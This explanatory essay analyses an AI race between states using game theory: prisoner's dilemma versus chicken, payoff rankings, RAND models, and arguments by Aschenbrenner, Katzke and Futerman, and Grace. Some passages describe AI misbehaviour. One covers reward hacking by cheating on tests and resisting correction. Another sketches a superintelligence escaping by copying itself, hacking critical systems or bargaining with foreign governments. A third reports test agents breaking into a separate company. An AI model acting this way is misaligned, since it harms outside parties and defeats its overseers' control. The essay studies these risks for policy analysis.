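# Chicken or prisoner's dilemma: how states rank the outcomes of an AI race

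## The four payoffs and the ranking that separates the two games

An AI race is a contest between states, in current discussion most often the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple model of it. Each of two states can race or hold back. Racing means developing the most capable AI as fast as possible and accepting less safety work. Holding back means slowing or pausing work on the most advanced systems, or continuing only at a pace that allows full safety work. These choices give four possible outcomes, and what a state should do depends on how it ranks them. Many writers describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, but swapping the two worst outcomes in that game's ranking turns it into chicken, in which a state does better to hold back when its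 rival races.

The description leaves out a lot. Private companies build most of the systems, governments can choose among many speeds, and more than two states may matter. But two states with two options are enough to show where people who call the race chicken disagree with people who call it a prisoner's dilemma.

Restraint is attractive because of the danger of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers train a modern system by rewarding the behaviour they want over many examples rather than specifying its goals directly, so the system may end up with some other goal that also produced the rewarded behaviour. For example, a system rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests might learn to pass them by any means, including cheating, when its developers wanted code that works. In a weak system, somebody can notice this fault and fix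 it. In the severe case, the system is capable enough to resist correction, and people lose control of it. Racing leaves a state less time for the safety work that could prevent this. The damage could reach well beyond the state that built the system, so a government has to worry about its rival's haste as well as its own.

Game theorists label the four outcomes with letters from the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the usual names: T for temptation, R for reward, P for punishment and S for sucker. Each letter stands for a state's payoff, or how much it values that outcome. In an AI race, the four outcomes are roughly as follows.

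- T is the payoff from racing alone. The state probably gets the most capable AI first, along with whatever military and economic advantages come with it. It also runs the lone-race risk, which is the probability of an AI catastrophe when one state races.
- R is the payoff when both hold back. Neither pulls ahead, the benefits of AI arrive later, and developers on both sides have time for full safety work.
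- P is the payoff when both race. Either might win, neither takes full care, and the probability of catastrophe is the mutual-race risk.
- S is the payoff from holding back alone. The state probably ends up behind a stronger rival, and it still lives with the lone-race risk, because the rival's system may go wrong.

### The prisoner's dilemma and chicken as payoff tables

A state's best reply is the option that gives it the highest payoff, taking its rival's choice as fixed. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which each state's choice is a best reply to the other's, so neither could gain by changing only its own choice.

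In the tables below, 4 is a state's best outcome and 1 its worst. State A's number comes first in each cell. The prisoner's dilemma has the ranking T > R > P > S:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is A's best reply in both cases (it "dominates" holding back), and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player with a dominant option needs to know only its own payoffs, so neither government needs to know the other's.

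In the familiar story, the police suspect two prisoners of a serious crime but can convict them only of a minor one. Each can stay silent or inform on the other, and informing brings a lighter sentence whatever the other does. The game is older than the story. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The players did not consistently defect (the literature's word for making the uncooperative choice), and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Flood and Dresher thought this counted against the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. Nash answered that the result was not evidence of what would be rational in a single round.

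W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* applies the same ranking to citizens who would each rather let others pay for national defence. A government solves that dilemma by taxing everyone. States have no such authority above them, so nobody can guarantee that a government will keep a promise of restraint. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) starts from this problem.

Chicken has the ranking T > R > S > P. Only the two lowest numbers have changed places:

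| Chicken | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A still does best by racing. If B races, A now does best by holding back, which gets it 2 instead of 1. Neither option therefore dominates. The game has two equilibria in which one state races while the other holds back, and a third in which each side randomises. Each state would prefer to be the one that races. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium in either table, even when both states fear disaster, as in chicken, because a state that is sure its rival will hold back gains by racing.

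Chicken is named after a dare in which two drivers speed towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses face and the other is a hero. If neither swerves, they crash. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, traces the comparison with the arms race to the philosopher Bertrand Russell in 1957 and the payoff table to Anatol Rapoport in 1965, both peace activists. O'Neill gives this history because early nuclear planners hardly used such tables, although many people believe they derived their strategy from them.

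For AI, driving straight means racing and swerving means holding back. The hero's reputation corresponds to a decisive lead, the loss of face to being behind a stronger rival, and the collision to an AI catastrophe that both states suffer. The analogy is imperfect, because a driver who goes straight while the other swerves does not crash, but a state that races alone might still lose control of what it builds. Oye also remarks that drivers need not enter the game. States have less choice, since a country that builds no advanced AI still has to live with what its rival builds.

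The political scientist Glenn Snyder compared the two games in a 1971 article on prisoner's dilemma and chicken models in international politics. He associated the prisoner's dilemma with arms races and the wider "security dilemma", in which states that would be content to leave each other alone arm because neither can be sure of the other. He associated chicken with crises, in which each side tries to make the other back down. A government in either game has to make its intentions believable, but in a prisoner's dilemma it needs the rival to trust that it will cooperate, while in chicken it needs the rival to fear that it will not give way. Snyder was judging which ranking fitted which kind of conflict, and others had judged differently. Russell had used chicken as an analogy for the nuclear arms race itself, so that race had been described as both games before anyone argued about AI.

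### Greed and fear

Two differences between payoffs distinguish these games from each other and from related games. Greed is T minus R, what a state gains by racing when its rival holds back. Fear is P minus S, what it gains by racing when its rival also races. Both terms describe payoffs rather than motives or emotions. A government with positive greed may want a lead for entirely defensive reasons, and dread of an AI catastrophe tends to reduce fear in this sense because it makes mutual racing look worse.

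Four outcomes can be ranked in twenty-four different orders. Only six remain under the mild assumption that a state prefers its rival to hold back, whatever the state itself does. This assumption means that R > S and T > P, and the signs of greed and fear then determine nearly all the rest of the ranking.

| | Fear positive (P > S) | Fear negative (S > P) |
|---|---|---|
| Greed positive (T > R) | Prisoner's dilemma if R > P, deadlock if P > R | Chicken |
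| Greed negative (R > T) | Stag hunt | Harmony |

The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. A hunter who runs after a passing rabbit eats a little, and the others eat nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, so each hunter stays put unless they doubt that the others will. A state with these preferences does not want to race if the others hold back, but it would rather race than be the only one holding back. The game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing.

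In harmony, holding back is the best reply to anything the rival does. A government would rank the outcomes this way if it thought racing too dangerous to be worth it, either to gain a lead or to keep up with a rival. Oye uses "harmony" more narrowly, for a state that prefers holding back alone to racing alone (S > T). His example is a free trader who thinks a country does best without tariffs even when every other country imposes them.

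Racing is the dominant strategy in both deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma, but a state in deadlock prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint (T > P > R > S), so an agreement on restraint would not help it. Oye repeats Harrison Wagner's warning that anyone who sees a conflict should consider deadlock before asking why the two sides failed to realise a shared interest. The warning applies to AI too, because two states racing at full speed would look the same from outside whether they were in a prisoner's dilemma and regretted the race or in deadlock and welcomed it.

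The terms greed and fear come from experiments in which people play the prisoner's dilemma for money. Researchers try to separate two reasons for defecting, the wish to take advantage of the other player (greed) and the wish not to be taken advantage of (fear). *Cooperation in PD Games* describes an experiment in which people played four one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, and measures tied to fear and greed helped to predict their choices. This is a little awkward for the theory, because all four games had the same ranking of outcomes. Defecting was therefore the best reply in each, and the sizes of the gaps between payoffs should have made no difference.

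Another way to look at the same quantities goes back to a 1973 proposal by Coombs, which Yam, Au and colleagues (2011), in *Risk and Prisoner's Dilemma*, develop into a measure of how risky it is to cooperate. Coombs treated the game as one person's choice between two gambles. Applied to states, holding back is a gamble that pays R or S, depending on what the rival does, and racing is a gamble that pays T or P. If a state thinks its rival will race with probability q, its expected gain from racing instead of holding back is

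(1 − q) × greed + q × fear.

In a prisoner's dilemma, greed and fear are both positive, so racing is the better choice at every value of q. In chicken, fear is negative, so the better choice depends on how likely the rival is to race. For example, a state with greed of 2 and fear of −6 (invented numbers) gains 2 − 8q from racing, which is positive only if it puts the chance that its rival races below one in four. If both signs are reversed, the game becomes a stag hunt, and the state races only when it puts that chance above one in four. A state that learns its rival is likely to race therefore has more reason to hold back in chicken, but more reason to race in a stag hunt.

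Analyzing a game played only once requires just the ranking of the payoffs. Oye explains that the distances between payoffs also matter, because they affect how easily cooperation lasts in a repeated game and because a large enough change in them turns one game into another. He counts a game as repeated only if one round leaves the payoffs of later rounds largely unchanged, which excludes surprise attack when the attacker has the advantage. An AI race that left its winner permanently dominant or ended in a loss of control would also be excluded. That is a reason to begin with the single round, although a long contest with many small leads would be closer to repeated play.

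The shift from one game to the other matters most for AI. If mutual racing becomes more dangerous in a prisoner's dilemma and nothing else changes, P falls. When P equals S, fear is zero, and the state has what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a weak prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is never worse than holding back and sometimes better. If P falls any further, the game becomes chicken. A worse outcome for a state that holds back alone lowers S, which moves the game back toward a prisoner's dilemma. So if a state would race against a restrained rival, it is in a prisoner's dilemma when it ranks mutual racing above holding back alone, and in chicken when it ranks mutual racing below.

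### Each government has its own ranking

The payoffs are a government's own valuations of the outcomes, which need not match what an outside expert would calculate or what would be good for the country's people. Given the same intelligence reports, a leader who thinks catastrophe very unlikely can be in a prisoner's dilemma while one who takes the risk seriously is in chicken. Oye lists ideology, economic conditions, military technology and domestic politics among the influences on how states value outcomes. O'Neill stresses that game theory does not determine the players' goals. The modeler has to choose them, and can include anger or the fortunes of a domestic faction as readily as the national interest.

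Each state's ranking involves only its own payoffs, so two rivals may be in different games. Suppose A has the ranking of a prisoner's dilemma and B that of chicken, and each knows the other's ranking. A races whatever B does. B prefers holding back alone to a mutual race, so it holds back and A races alone. If B instead has the ranking of a stag hunt, it would hold back if A did, but it knows that A will race, so it races too. Both then end up with an outcome they like less than mutual restraint.

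When A has the prisoner's dilemma ranking and B has the chicken ranking, B ends up with its second-worst outcome because A does best by racing whatever B does. Persuading A that B would also race regardless would not help, because A would still race. If A also had the chicken ranking, the same persuasion could help B a great deal, because A would then hold back. A government that privately ranks mutual racing last therefore has a motive to pretend otherwise, and its public statements about its willingness to race are weak evidence of its real ranking.

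## The prisoner's dilemma account of the race

Most arguments against an American pause in AI development start from what China would do next. A pause would hand China the lead if China carried on, and would give up a possible American lead if China paused too. On this view, racing is the better choice in both cases, so greed and fear are both positive. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, this reading is mostly taken for granted in public debate.

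In October 2025, a public Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, gave a short version of the prisoner's dilemma account when he replied the same month that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, quotes this line as a precise statement of the dominant view, then argues against that view. Pethokoukis returned to the theme in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* (2026), where he asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had been first to unveil a powerful AI system in late 2022.

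Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), made a similar argument against a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. In *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (ITIF, September 2026), he says that China will not stop just because the United States does, and that a ban would do nothing to remove the underlying risks. His second claim is a reply to the most obvious defence of a pause, that it makes a catastrophe less likely. If China builds the same dangerous system, Americans still have to live with it, and they have less say in how it works.

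Some of these objections would hold even if China agreed to stop. Castro expects advanced AI to speed up medical research and lower costs for families, and any pause would postpone that. AEI's *Stop the AI Pause*, a reply to an earlier pause proposal, mentions work at the Cleveland Clinic on detecting strokes, heart attacks and cancers early. Someone who thinks these losses outweigh the danger has deadlock preferences, and should oppose even a treaty both sides were certain to keep. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, a commentary from September 2026, is closer to that position, because it makes any American slowdown conditional on Chinese restraint.

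### What a rival's lead could mean

The argument is strongest when falling behind is permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects a country with superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than the smartest people, to run billions of automated scientists and engineers and make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

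Aschenbrenner compares the race to the 1991 Gulf War, in which he estimates that the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. It might even let a country destroy its rival's nuclear forces before they could launch, for instance by finding submarines that can't be tracked today. If AI systems took over AI research and progress became extremely fast, a lead of a few months might be enough.

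On this view, S (the payoff from holding back alone) is terrible. The country that waited would never catch up, and its rival could dictate terms to it indefinitely. Aschenbrenner adds that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent, using robot police and soldiers that never disobey.

Aschenbrenner expects a treaty to fail for a related reason. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals fairly safely, because each kept thousands of warheads and a cheat would have gained very little by secretly building more. If both had promised to keep none, a handful of hidden bombs would have given a cheat a large advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks an AI agreement would be more like a promise to keep none, since a country that broke it might need only months to gain a decisive lead. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* instead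 cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that five recognised states had nuclear weapons when countries ratified it and four more have acquired them since. Four in more than half a century might also count as success, though the article credits American military protection for most of the restraint.

Aschenbrenner says the risks are greatest when two rivals are neck and neck, because neither can risk slowing down, and he warns that even the winner's victory might be pyrrhic. He therefore thinks P is very bad, but S is worse. He hopes for a lead long enough to use some of it for safety. A two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months at a critical moment to check that it still controlled its systems, which a two-month lead would not allow. Once an American victory was certain, he would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference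 in exchange for safety rules.

In Aschenbrenner's account, a state that races alone also gets time for careful work, which makes racing alone look better than it does in a simple two-by-two table. But this benefit depends on the rival staying behind, and he doubts it will. He thinks China could build power stations faster than the United States and steal the American algorithms. In that case, racing would put the United States in the close contest that he considers most dangerous.

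### The RAND model

Aschenbrenner's argument compares a large advantage with a large danger without giving numbers for either. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) put both into a small model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In the model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Both countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace (holding back) and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk (racing).

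The payoffs depend on four quantities.

- A is the value of developing AGI first.
- B is the value of coming second. It is positive, because the second country can still adopt the technology.
- x is the chance that a country which holds back gets there first when its rival races. It is less than one half. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- c is a cost that both countries pay if either of them races. It covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

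A country pays c even if it held back and still finished first, provided that its rival was racing. Both countries also have the same information and the same payoffs. The expected payoffs are then:

T = (1 − x)A + xB − c

R = 0.5A + 0.5B

P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c

S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Greed and fear are therefore:

greed = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

fear = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

Against a rival that holds back, racing raises a country's chance of being first from one half to 1 − x. Against a rival that races, it raises the chance from x to one half. The increase is 0.5 − x both times, and coming first instead of second is worth A − B, so the product is what a country gains by racing before it counts the danger. Fear is positive as long as A is larger than B. R is also larger than P, because c is positive. The only remaining question is whether greed is positive, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

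(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger than the left side, Abraham and colleagues call the result a coordination game. The players then rank the outcomes as they would in a stag hunt.

As an invented example, suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. Racing then raises a country's chance of being first by 25 percentage points, and coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, so the gain from racing is 20. The table shows the payoffs for shared costs of 10 and 30.

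| | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| T, races alone | 70 | 50 |
| R, both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| P, both race | 50 | 30 |
| S, holds back alone | 30 | 10 |
| Greed (T − R) | 10 | −10 |
| Fear (P − S) | 20 | 20 |

With a cost of 10, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both held back. With a cost of 30, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better to hold back too, because racing would lower its payoff from 60 to 50. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, but so is mutual racing, because a country that expects its rival to race gets 30 by racing and only 10 by holding back.

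American officials have made the same comparison informally. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, on military AI, as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. In the model's terms, he is claiming that the gain from racing exceeds c.

A country that holds back together with its rival already has an even chance of being first, so racing can gain it at most half of A − B. This limit is 40 in the example, and a country gets close to it only if the slower side has almost no chance of being first. If c is above the limit, the race cannot be a prisoner's dilemma, however much racing improves a country's chances. A person who believes that an AI race could kill everyone probably puts c far above half the value of winning, and so cannot use this model to argue that racing is best whatever the rival does.

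Such a person can still argue for racing because the rival will race. If a country thinks the rival will race with probability q, its expected gain from racing in the example is 20 − (1 − q)c. If the cost c is 30, it should race only if q is more than one in three. If c is 200, twice the value of winning, it should race only if q is more than nine in ten. The argument then depends almost entirely on Castro's claim that China will not stop. A country that is sure of this would race in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, but good evidence of Chinese restraint would change its decision only in the stag hunt.

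The size of A − B is disputed. A RAND study of early leads in AGI describes one view in which rivals invest and imitate until the leader's advantage erodes, and another in which the leader makes its advantage permanent. Aschenbrenner's scenario depends on a permanent lead, which would make A − B much larger, so the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma even at a much higher cost.

The model also leaves out the benefits that Castro and AEI are afraid of losing. In the single-round game, AGI is certain to arrive and slowing down does not in itself lower a country's payoff, so mutual restraint always beats mutual racing and deadlock is impossible. Suppose instead that waiting lowered each country's payoff by 15 when both held back. With c at 10, R would fall from 60 to 45, below the 50 from mutual racing, and both countries would be in deadlock. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only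 if the danger is large enough to make mutual restraint worth the wait, but small enough that a country would still race against a restrained rival.

### Why chicken cannot appear in the model

In the table, fear is 20 whether the shared cost is 10 or 30, and it would still be 20 if the cost were 1,000. Once its rival races, a country bears the shared cost c whatever it does, so holding back lowers its chance of being first without making it any safer.

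The model cannot produce a game of chicken if c is positive. Greed equals fear minus c, so a positive c makes greed smaller than fear, but chicken requires greed to be positive and fear to be negative. That is possible only if c is negative, which would mean that racing made both countries safer.

Abraham and colleagues discuss chicken in an appendix and dismiss it as unrealistic for AGI. They give two ways of producing it. Both assume that the slower country is more likely to finish first. The first also assumes that c is negative, and it works if c is negative enough. The second also assumes a larger payoff for coming second than for coming first. The appendix is mistaken about the second, because 0.5 − x and A − B are then both negative, so their product is positive and racing is still the better reply to racing.

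Making the catastrophe worse does not eliminate fear either. The model subtracts c from a prize that the winner keeps, which is odd if c includes human extinction. If a catastrophe also destroys the prize, fear becomes 20 times the chance of survival. That might be very small, but it stays positive as long as the chance of survival is the same with one racer as with two.

The model therefore rules out chicken by what it assumes about risk, so it is not evidence that a real AI race isn't a game of chicken. Abraham and colleagues list the fixed cost among their limitations and accept that the game would change if two racers made a catastrophe more likely than one. They also mention that countries may disagree about the dangers or have different amounts to gain. But they say that in the games they analyse, a country always wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will.

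### Adding sabotage

A country that fears its rival's lead could also attack the rival's AI programme. Aschenbrenner expects strong incentives to do so, because a country that is behind may have only a short time to disable the leader's computing clusters before the lead becomes irreversible.

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the United States and China in a series of games that include sabotage. The first is a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation produces the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for both countries to sabotage each other. This waste differs from that in the model of Abraham and colleagues, where both countries only hurry.

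Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a preemptive strike, and destabilising "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each worsens the competition and the instability. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, since game theorists usually expect repetition to help cooperation by giving players future benefits to protect. Prospects improve when Root includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems, which he concludes could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation. Shared danger has a similar effect in the model of Abraham and colleagues, where a larger c turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

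## Whether one racer is enough to cause a catastrophe

A driver who swerves in the game of chicken can't crash, whatever the other driver does. Likewise, a state playing chicken over AI expects to avoid the worst outcome by holding back. Whether it can depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If a rival's misaligned system could kill everyone, holding back wouldn't be enough to protect the state's own people.

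A state can have the preferences of chicken even if one racer is enough to cause a catastrophe. In deciding how to answer a racing rival, it compares the danger from one racer (the lone-race risk) with the danger from two (the mutual-race risk), and any danger common to both makes no difference to the choice. Suppose one racer brings a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a second would raise that to 11 per cent, holding back keeps the risk only one percentage point lower, and the state would probably fall behind. If a second would raise it to 40 per cent, holding back keeps the risk thirty points lower, and a government might well accept second place for that. The driving analogy is exact only when the lone-race risk is zero.

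### Loss of control, war and misuse

The RAND model in the previous section puts several kinds of catastrophe into a single cost. They differ in how many racers they need.

One racer can cause a catastrophe by losing control of its AI. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call loss of control a public cost because it threatens both the developer and its rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how the danger could cross borders. A system much cleverer than its developers could spread copies of itself over the internet, break into critical systems to gain bargaining power, or offer its code to foreign governments with a promise of world domination. The victim need not have an AI programme. In a much smaller case in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging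 Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, but it also shows that harm can reach a company that did not build the agents.

One racer is enough to provoke a war between great powers if another state attacks to stop it, and the attacker need not be racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state whose rival was close to superintelligence would be in danger whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it, and so might attack first. It could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a system during training. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then to physical strikes, then to a wider war. Preventive attacks have been considered before. Bertrand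 Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack might also make everyone safer, since a state that expected sabotage might never race for superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cautions that this standoff is stable only while countries can see into each other's projects and disrupt them.

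Misuse is likely to grow with the number of developers. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had limited expertise when it released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people, and Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a similar group could do far more damage with an AI system that guided it through making a lethal virus. Such a group could get a capable system by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough chips can run. Two hurried developers give thieves two targets, and they need to succeed only against the one with worse security. The case that a second racer matters is therefore clearer for a government that mainly fears terrorism than for one that mainly fears loss of control.

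### Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a state that races endangers everyone, including itself. The title refers to proposals for an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. They argue from two assumptions behind those proposals. The first is Aschenbrenner's claim that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival.

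If both are true, a rival that saw defeat coming would have reason to attack before the project finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons it might not attack. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, so there would be nobody to beat. The racing state might hide its project, but data centres of the necessary size are hard to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

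Loss of control also looks worse under these assumptions. A system that could defeat the armies of great powers would threaten the state that built it just as seriously if it escaped. It would also be more likely to escape, because a lead is decisive only if capabilities jump faster than rivals can follow, and that is probably too fast for methods of control to keep up.

Even a state that kept control of its AI would face a third danger, concentration of power. Whoever commanded the system, perhaps one company or one part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as over foreign enemies, so an American victory might end American democracy. A state can avoid this danger by holding back, but holding back would not protect it from a rival's loss of control.

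Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome and will race only if it expects the other to. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, R is 10, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0. (Their table prints the T and S payoffs in the reverse of the usual order, but the text makes the intended ranking clear.) Greed is then −8 and fear is 1, so a state should hold back unless it thinks the chance that its rival will race is above eight in nine. These numbers are only illustrative, but they fit the general claim that verification can support restraint even when it is far from perfect.

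Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, especially while policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a state would be more likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at an explosive rate.

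A more basic objection is that states may want more than security. Katzke and Futerman hold that if superintelligence brings a "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval, both states would prefer that nobody built it. That follows if states want only security, because a secure state gains nothing by racing against a rival that is holding back. But a government that also wanted cures, economic growth or dominance for their own sake would weigh these against the risk, and might still choose to race alone.

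They also give an example that shows how easily restraint can fail. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control at 10 per cent. If it stops, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. A state concerned only with its own survival might consider a Chinese superintelligence equally bad whether or not China kept control of it. Stopping then carries a 20 per cent chance of the worst outcome, compared with 10 per cent for building, so the United States builds. Katzke and Futerman answer that it would have no reason to build if it trusted China to hold back. This is right, but in this example a one-in-five chance that China will build is enough to start a race, while in their table it takes a chance of eight in nine.

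Treating foreign domination as no better than extinction also explains why they arrive at a stag hunt rather than chicken. A state with that ranking has nothing left to lose by racing once it is sure that its rival will succeed. In chicken, a government would rather be subordinate than accept a higher chance that everyone dies. Katzke and Futerman recount that the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues recall a Cold War slogan with the opposite ranking, "Better dead than Red".

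In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also reject the prisoner's dilemma account, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. A government that races because it wants to race alone may therefore end up in a mutual race. One would expect a rival with stag hunt preferences to respond by racing, but a rival with chicken preferences would do better to give way.

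### Katja Grace's case that AI is not an arms race

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, asks whether racing makes sense even for a selfish player. Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the risks of their work, compares three small games. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In what she calls a suicide race, everyone loses ten units if anybody builds, and builders still pay their costs. The last game is a mixture of these, with a 50 per cent chance of doom if anybody builds and an ordinary arms race otherwise. Her rules give these payoffs:

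| | Arms race | Suicide race | 50 per cent chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, builds alone | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| R, neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P, both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| S, only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Greed (T − R) | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Fear (P − S) | 9 | −1 | 4 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Harmony | Stag hunt |

Grace stresses that she made the numbers up. She argues that even simple models leave it unclear whether AI is an arms race. Under the same rules, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of doom is below 45 per cent, a stag hunt if it is between 45 and 90 per cent, and harmony if it is higher. The game is never chicken because, as in the RAND model, the first builder brings all of the danger and a second adds none.

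The following year, in an article for *Time*, she listed factors that a better model would need, including how much the danger rises when additional parties speed up. She also suggested replacing the arms race analogy with that of a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that although the ice may break under a sprinter, Bob might sprint anyway, so it would be better to sprint first and more carefully than Bob. A single sprinter could drown the whole crowd, and a second would strain the ice further.

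*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) addresses the objection that AI must be a race because people are plainly racing. Grace points out that people can be mistaken about what is in their interest, like chess champions who play chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She imagines several cities dragging wooden horses through their gates, each anxious to get one in before its enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. This example illustrates loss of control less well than the ice does, because the soldiers attack the city that let them in. A neighbour that left its own horse outside would be safe, at least at first, like a driver who swerves.

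Grace's opponents can accept most of this and still want to race. She reports hearing from friends that if the rival will build powerful AI anyway, and there is any hope of surviving it, even a slightly better future under one's own side is worth racing for. This argument is strongest if a second racer adds very little danger.

### What a second racer adds

A second racer gives the first less time for the safety checks that Aschenbrenner hopes a long lead would allow. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials afraid of falling behind would tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control. By comparison, Compton's limit for the risk of igniting the atmosphere was three in a million.

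A second racer also adds another attempt that could go wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several powers taking this gamble as "global Russian roulette". The danger might also continue after one state wins, because the loser could still build its own superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues note that their model leaves out this possibility.

A state that holds back may even make the racer safer. In a more detailed model, Grace has each player divide its effort between safety and capabilities, with some of one player's safety work helping the other. In one case, misaligned AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and the rival does no safety work. The other player would have an even chance of finishing first if it also did no safety work, and no chance if it worked only on safety. If half of its safety work carries over to the rival, it still does best to work only on safety, because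 it prefers a safer victory for the rival to an unsafe victory of its own. The rival loses that help once the careful player starts racing. States might also stop warning each other, since a state in a close race has reason to hide a dangerous failure that would reveal how far its programme had got.

Two racers are also more likely than one to get into a crisis by accident. AI capability is harder to measure than the number of planes or missiles, so both sides may believe they would win a war, as Rendall and colleagues point out. Secret cyberattacks make this worse, because a government may enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy has already compromised its systems.

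On the other hand, the first racer might hurry just as much without a second. Its own companies may be competing, or its leaders may not believe that the rival has stopped. If the two states build their systems by similar methods, or one steals from the other, both systems may have the same fault, in which case the second adds little risk. A second racer that was more careful than the first could reduce the danger by winning. Having a second racer could also make war less likely, because on Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, a country that thinks it can still win has less reason to attack than one that has fallen hopelessly behind.

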